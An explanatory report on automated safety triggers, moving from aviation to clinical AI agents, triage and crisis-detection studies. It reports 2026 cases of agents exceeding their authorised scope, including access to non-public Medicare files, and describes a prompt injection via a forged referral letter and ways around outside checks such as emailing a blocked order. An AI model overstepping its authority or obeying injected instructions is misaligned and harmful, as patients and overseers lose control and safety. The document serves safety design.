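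1. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain.
2. If a collision is imminent, it prompts the pilot to act, as Host, in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, explains.
3. If the pilot does not respond, it rolls the wings level at the last instant and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.
4. It then returns control. The pilot can also override it.

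Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the count at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The current total is probably higher, since Lockheed Martin's page appears to predate 2020, describing installations that year as a future plan. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre and came round when his aircraft was already pulling up.

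These figures come from the organisations that built the system. They leave out needless activations and crashes it failed to prevent, so they are weak support for the laboratory's claim that it can prevent 98% of such crashes. Still, an unconscious student would probably not have been better off with an approval step.

The system is tolerable because it acts late. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that intervened at the first sign of danger would interrupt them constantly. They would probably learn to override it, much as Therac-25 operators learned to press P. A conscious pilot who meant to pull up would normally have done so before the last instant, so an intervention at that point is unlikely to be wrong.

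Like Auto GCAS, MCAS took control without pilot approval, so automatic action alone does not explain the MAX crashes. Auto GCAS makes one brief manoeuvre in a direction that is nearly always safe, and pilots know about it. The Air Force has since extended it to the F-35, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that two types of Navy aircraft will get it too. The system's job has stayed the same during this expansion, and Lockheed Martin finished flight tests on the F-35 before the system entered service on that aircraft.

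There is much less evidence for a similar idea in civil aviation. Garmin's emergency Autoland, which can land a small aircraft when the pilot cannot, is on more than 2,500 aircraft. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation outside testing, which was successful. One success is weak evidence of reliability, because even a system that failed half the time would have a 50% chance of succeeding on its first attempt.

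### How far this applies to care

Auto GCAS can calculate the last safe moment to act because engineers know how an F-16 responds to its controls and where the ground is. An opioid pump cannot be as precise because patients vary more than aircraft do. Suppose that, after the first warning sign, one patient stops breathing in 4 minutes and another in 20. If a pause takes two minutes to have an effect, the pump must stop within two minutes of the warning sign to protect the first patient. That is 16 minutes earlier than necessary for the second, and many patients like the second would have recovered without a pause. A limit set late enough to avoid unnecessary pauses in most patients could therefore be too late for the frailest.

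Zhu and colleagues describe the same difficulty in radiotherapy, where AI outlines organs on scans so that the beam can avoid them. The software may fail on uncommon anatomy or poor images, and occasionally draws an organ in the wrong part of the body. They still want to borrow safeguards from other industries, such as requiring a doctor to review the outlines when the anatomy is high-risk or the software's confidence is low. Using low confidence to trigger a review helps only if confidence falls when the software is wrong. Zhu and colleagues chose examples to illustrate their lessons and did not test whether the borrowed safeguards help patients.

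Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators and take regular checks, while few clinicians rehearse taking over from an AI. Two or three pilots also look after a single aircraft, whereas a nurse may have several patients. Both differences suggest that handovers could go worse in care than in aviation. But a doctor who treats most of her patients without the AI gets regular practice, and may have hours to sort out a doubtful prescription.

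Accident investigations are also a biased sample. They show how a handover failed but provide little evidence of how often handovers fail, because handovers that go well are rarely investigated. To estimate the failure rate for a clinical AI, a hospital would need to record every handover, including the ones that went well.

None of these objections applies fully to the Therac-25, which harmed patients in ordinary hospitals. Its history also suggests that drift may be harder to detect in care than in aviation. BEA recovered recordings of 1,300 measurements from an aircraft that had spent nearly two years on the seabed. When a Therac-25 burned a woman in Yakima, Washington, the hospital staff investigated her heating pad and eventually recorded "cause unknown". They later said they had not suspected the machine because AECL claimed to have made it at least 100,000 times safer after the Hamilton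 accident. They recognised the overdose only after the machine burned a second patient about a year later.

US hospitals did not have to report such injuries at the time. A government study found that the agency regulating medical devices learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Congress tightened the reporting rules in 1990. But seriously ill patients often get worse for reasons unrelated to their equipment, so staff could still mistake the effects of an AI's error for the course of a disease.

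## Do limits and triggers work when the system is a language model?

An insulin pump reads one number and changes one rate. A language-model agent that renews prescriptions reads whatever a patient types, along with letters and notes in the record, and may be able to search files, send messages and place orders. No single reading can be used to decide when it should stop. Some of its limits may also be only written instructions, which a model can follow a thousand times and then break the next time.

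### Instructions and outside checks

A clinic that never wants its agent to order opioids can write "do not order opioids" in the model's instructions. The model then processes that sentence together with everything else in the conversation, which might include the patient's pleas and a hospital letter that recommends oxycodone. The clinic could instead have a separate program check each order against a list and refuse opioids, whatever the model has written.

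Proposals from 2026 favour the separate program. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and argue for a check every time an agent uses a tool, because that is when its text turns into action. Checking only at login is too loose, since an agent often has more authority than the person it is serving. For example, a patient cannot send a prescription to a pharmacy but the clinic's agent can, so a patient who persuades the agent to send one is in effect using the clinic's authority. Security researchers call this the "confused deputy" problem.

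The misleading text may also come from someone other than the patient. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in a document or web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. A forged referral letter could contain such instructions. The outside program blocks the opioid order whether or not it detects the hidden text.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a more elaborate version, with checks at seven points between the agent's first plan and the final log entry. Besides allowing or refusing an action, the software can change, postpone or reverse it, pause the agent, narrow the agent's permissions, or refer the case to a person. It also tracks what happens during the session so that, for example, an agent that has read a confidential file can lose its permission to send messages outside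 the organisation.

Tallam built the part that makes these decisions, each of which took only microseconds, but has not tested the full system on a live agent. The design blocks an action unless every relevant check approves it. That is a sensible default for a bank transfer, but in care a faulty check could leave a patient without tablets, so the design would need a clinical fallback.

### Agents that exceeded their scope

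In 2026, independent institutes and AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, reported cases of agents exceeding their authorised scope. One reported case involved access to non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Some others happened during tests that were supposed to keep the agents away from outside systems.

These reports are good evidence that developers cannot assume an agent will stay within its intended task. They also weaken the case for outside checks a little, since these can fail if someone has set them up wrongly or left a way around them. A hospital that blocks opioid orders at the pharmacy link would also need to make sure the agent cannot send the same order by email.

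The reports are much weaker evidence about how often a clinical agent would exceed its scope. Many of the agents had general computing tools and were working on security tasks, while a renewal agent might have only four or five narrow functions. Incident reports also omit most occasions when agents stayed within their limits. The Medicare case concerned access to files, so it does not show that an agent made a wrong treatment decision or harmed a patient.

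### The Clinical Harness step by step

The Clinical Harness, the design by Xu and colleagues for osteoporosis care, applies outside checks to a whole course of treatment. It divides the work among nine AI components, which they call skills, and separate software decides when each may run. A typical case would go like this:

1. Registration. Before any patient is involved, each component gets a card listing the patients it may be used for, the data it needs, its fallback and the human review it requires. The harness will not run an unregistered component.
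2. Screening. A patient has a CT scan for some other reason. The harness checks the image quality and scanner settings, and a component estimates bone density from the scan.
3. Branching. A low-risk patient may receive advice on bone health. For a high-risk patient, the harness also starts the components that support diagnosis and estimate fracture risk.
4. Proposal. Another component combines these results with the patient's preferences and any reasons to avoid a drug, then suggests a treatment. It cannot prescribe, place an order or adjust a dose.
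5. Approval. A clinician confirms, changes or rejects the suggestion.
6. Follow-up. A new fracture, falling bone density or missed medication can reopen the risk assessment.

An agent may propose the next step, but the harness decides whether to permit it. If two components disagree, the harness reconciles their results under set rules or refers the case for review, rather than silently averaging them. An unrecognised input stops the process. If clinicians repeatedly override a component, the harness can restrict or suspend it.

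Xu and colleagues have not tested the harness with patients, and their paper contains no data or code. Fixed branches should make the system easier to test than an agent that plans freely. But patients whose problems fit none of the branches would go to a clinician, and the paper does not estimate how many.

### What an outside check misses

Suppose a woman asks to renew a diuretic, a drug that makes the body lose water. The drug is on the permitted list, her dose has not changed and her last kidney test was normal, so the outside program approves the renewal. But she mentioned during the conversation that she had "hardly kept anything down since Sunday". Taking a diuretic while vomiting can cause dangerous dehydration, and her remark is the only sign of the problem. A program that checks drugs and doses cannot interpret that remark, so her safety depends on the model recognising the danger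 and escalating the case.

The designers could reduce this risk by asking every patient a fixed question, such as "Have you vomited in the past three days?", and having a simple rule in the outside program stop the renewal if the answer is yes. This helps only with dangers that somebody thought to ask about, and only if patients answer accurately. Hard stops, like the ones that keep controlled drugs out of Utah's pilot, also cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw.

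Outside software can therefore enforce a pause reliably but still depend on the model to detect the danger. Most of the evidence on whether models do detect it comes from tests of chatbots.

### Recognising a medical emergency

In January 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls this the first independent safety evaluation of the service. The researchers described a patient's symptoms and asked ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. They ran each case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and sex.

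| Case | Responses | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma attack | 32 | 28 (88%) | – |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 (16%) | – |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis or torn aorta | 128 | 0 | – |
| Problems safe to monitor at home | 128 | – | 83 (65%) |

The widely reported finding that the service missed 52% of emergencies comes from the first two rows. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses, and the service missed none of the 128 classic emergencies, so 52% is not a general miss rate. In several of its asthma replies, the service treated the patient's ability to still speak in full sentences as reassuring. This pattern is worrying for prescribing, because someone renewing tablets is more likely to be getting slowly worse than to be having a stroke.

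False alarms were common too. The service recommended seeing a doctor in 95% of home-care cases without test results or vital signs, compared with 34% of those with them. A renewal program often lacks such data. If it escalated this readily, it would send clinicians many harmless cases, which leads reviewers to approve by habit.

The miss rate also depends on how researchers ask the question. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same emergency cases to six other models, using one version of each. The models missed 17% when they answered the original prompt, 21% when they answered a more natural message with a letter, and 50% when they answered the natural message in their own words. Every miss in the last group was advice to see a doctor the same day, which the graders counted as less urgent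 than going to the emergency department immediately.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues found the opposite in a separate experiment with an asthma case they wrote themselves. Three of the five models recommended emergency care all 25 times when they answered in their own words, but no more than 6 times out of 25 when they had to choose a lettered answer.

Software that routes patients needs an output it can process, such as a letter or code. It would act on that output even if the model's explanation told the patient to call an ambulance. Developers therefore need to test a trigger in the exact format the finished system will use.

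### Recognising a suicidal crisis

Chatbots now respond quite consistently when a user explicitly discloses suicidal thoughts. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, each opening with such a disclosure. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of the conversations. The scripted user then declined help up to ten times. The average number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended help ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

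A chatbot that repeats a recommendation may still give poor care. Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked about the user's safety after the subject changed. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal but seldom mentioned outside help again. The chatbots asked what was stopping the person from seeking outside help in only 2% of the replies that urged it. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer chatbot persisted less than the older one, so a developer cannot assume that a safeguard tested in one version will work as well in the next.

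*Between Help and Harm* (2025) found that several models were generally reliable when users disclosed a crisis explicitly, but that every model tested handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations that included both kinds of signal. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria clinicians had set for recognising the crisis.

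In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still left out at least one step the clinicians wanted for connecting the person to help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with missing steps and found that the model offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and none in 5.5%.

Their study also includes an example of a badly aimed trigger. One model returned no text in 34.2% of conversations with escalating distress, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues attribute this to a safety filter responding to the wrong signal. Returning no text is a poor fallback when someone is in crisis, and a milder withdrawal may also do harm. Judd (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that one open model became less likely to invite further conversation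 as signs of risk accumulated.

ChatGPT Health has a separate trigger for suicide risk that displays a banner directing users to the 988 crisis line, as Medical Economics explains. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. In one high-risk scenario, it appeared all 16 times when the message contained only symptoms and history, but never when the message also included laboratory results and vital signs, even though those results did not make the person any safer.

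### Two detectors on real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied real users of Ash, a mental health chatbot. Ash has two safeguards: the conversational model itself and a separate classifier that looks for suicide and self-harm risk. To check them, the researchers had another language model screen 20,000 conversations. It flagged 800. Clinicians reviewed the flagged conversations that the classifier had missed and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. The conversational model had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80, so it responded to most of the cases the classifier was known to have missed.

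One user made up a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not respond. A list of forbidden drugs does not have this problem, because each drug has a known name.

Several of the researchers work for the company behind Ash. Their main audit had no way to find cases that the screening model had missed, so they had clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without seeing how the model had classified them. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. This result is encouraging but imprecise, because six successes out of six are compatible with a miss rate as high as 39%, by the calculation used earlier for Utah's reviewed cases.

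The same sample shows why even a good detector produces many false alarms. The screening model flagged 11 of the 600 conversations and was right about six. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless conversations, but these outnumbered the conversations that involved risk by about 100 to one. At these rates, a service with 10,000 conversations a day would have about 100 true alarms and 83 false ones. If each alarm took a clinician ten minutes, reviewing them all would take more than 30 hours of staff time a day.

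### Home and social care

There is very little evidence from home and social care. The closest test is *InvisibleBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI that supports caregivers. It gave four models 17 simulated scenarios. On average, the models detected 36.9% of crises that the caregiver stated outright and 13.8% of those only hinted at, for example by saying they did not know how much longer they could go on. A language model graded the responses, and the results are provisional. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and the near-perfect first replies in Nepal and colleagues' study suggest that newer models do much better with explicit statements.

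*InvisibleBench* concludes that such products need fixed rules that refer a crisis to a person, instead of relying on the model to notice it. Such rules could work well for outright statements but would probably do little for hints, which the models missed most often.

The benchmark tests conversation, so it provides no evidence about an agent that schedules care visits or changes a care plan. Insulin pumps work in people's homes, but they have a sensor that detects the danger they are meant to prevent. If a man with dementia stops eating, there may be no data to show it until a care worker opens his fridge.

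A home care agency could still enforce some limits from outside the language model. It could prevent scheduling software from cancelling a visit that includes medication unless a manager approves, and it could test that rule in an afternoon. Finding out whether the software detects that someone needs an extra visit would take a study that follows clients for months and counts missed meals, falls and hospital admissions. Such published studies are hard to find.
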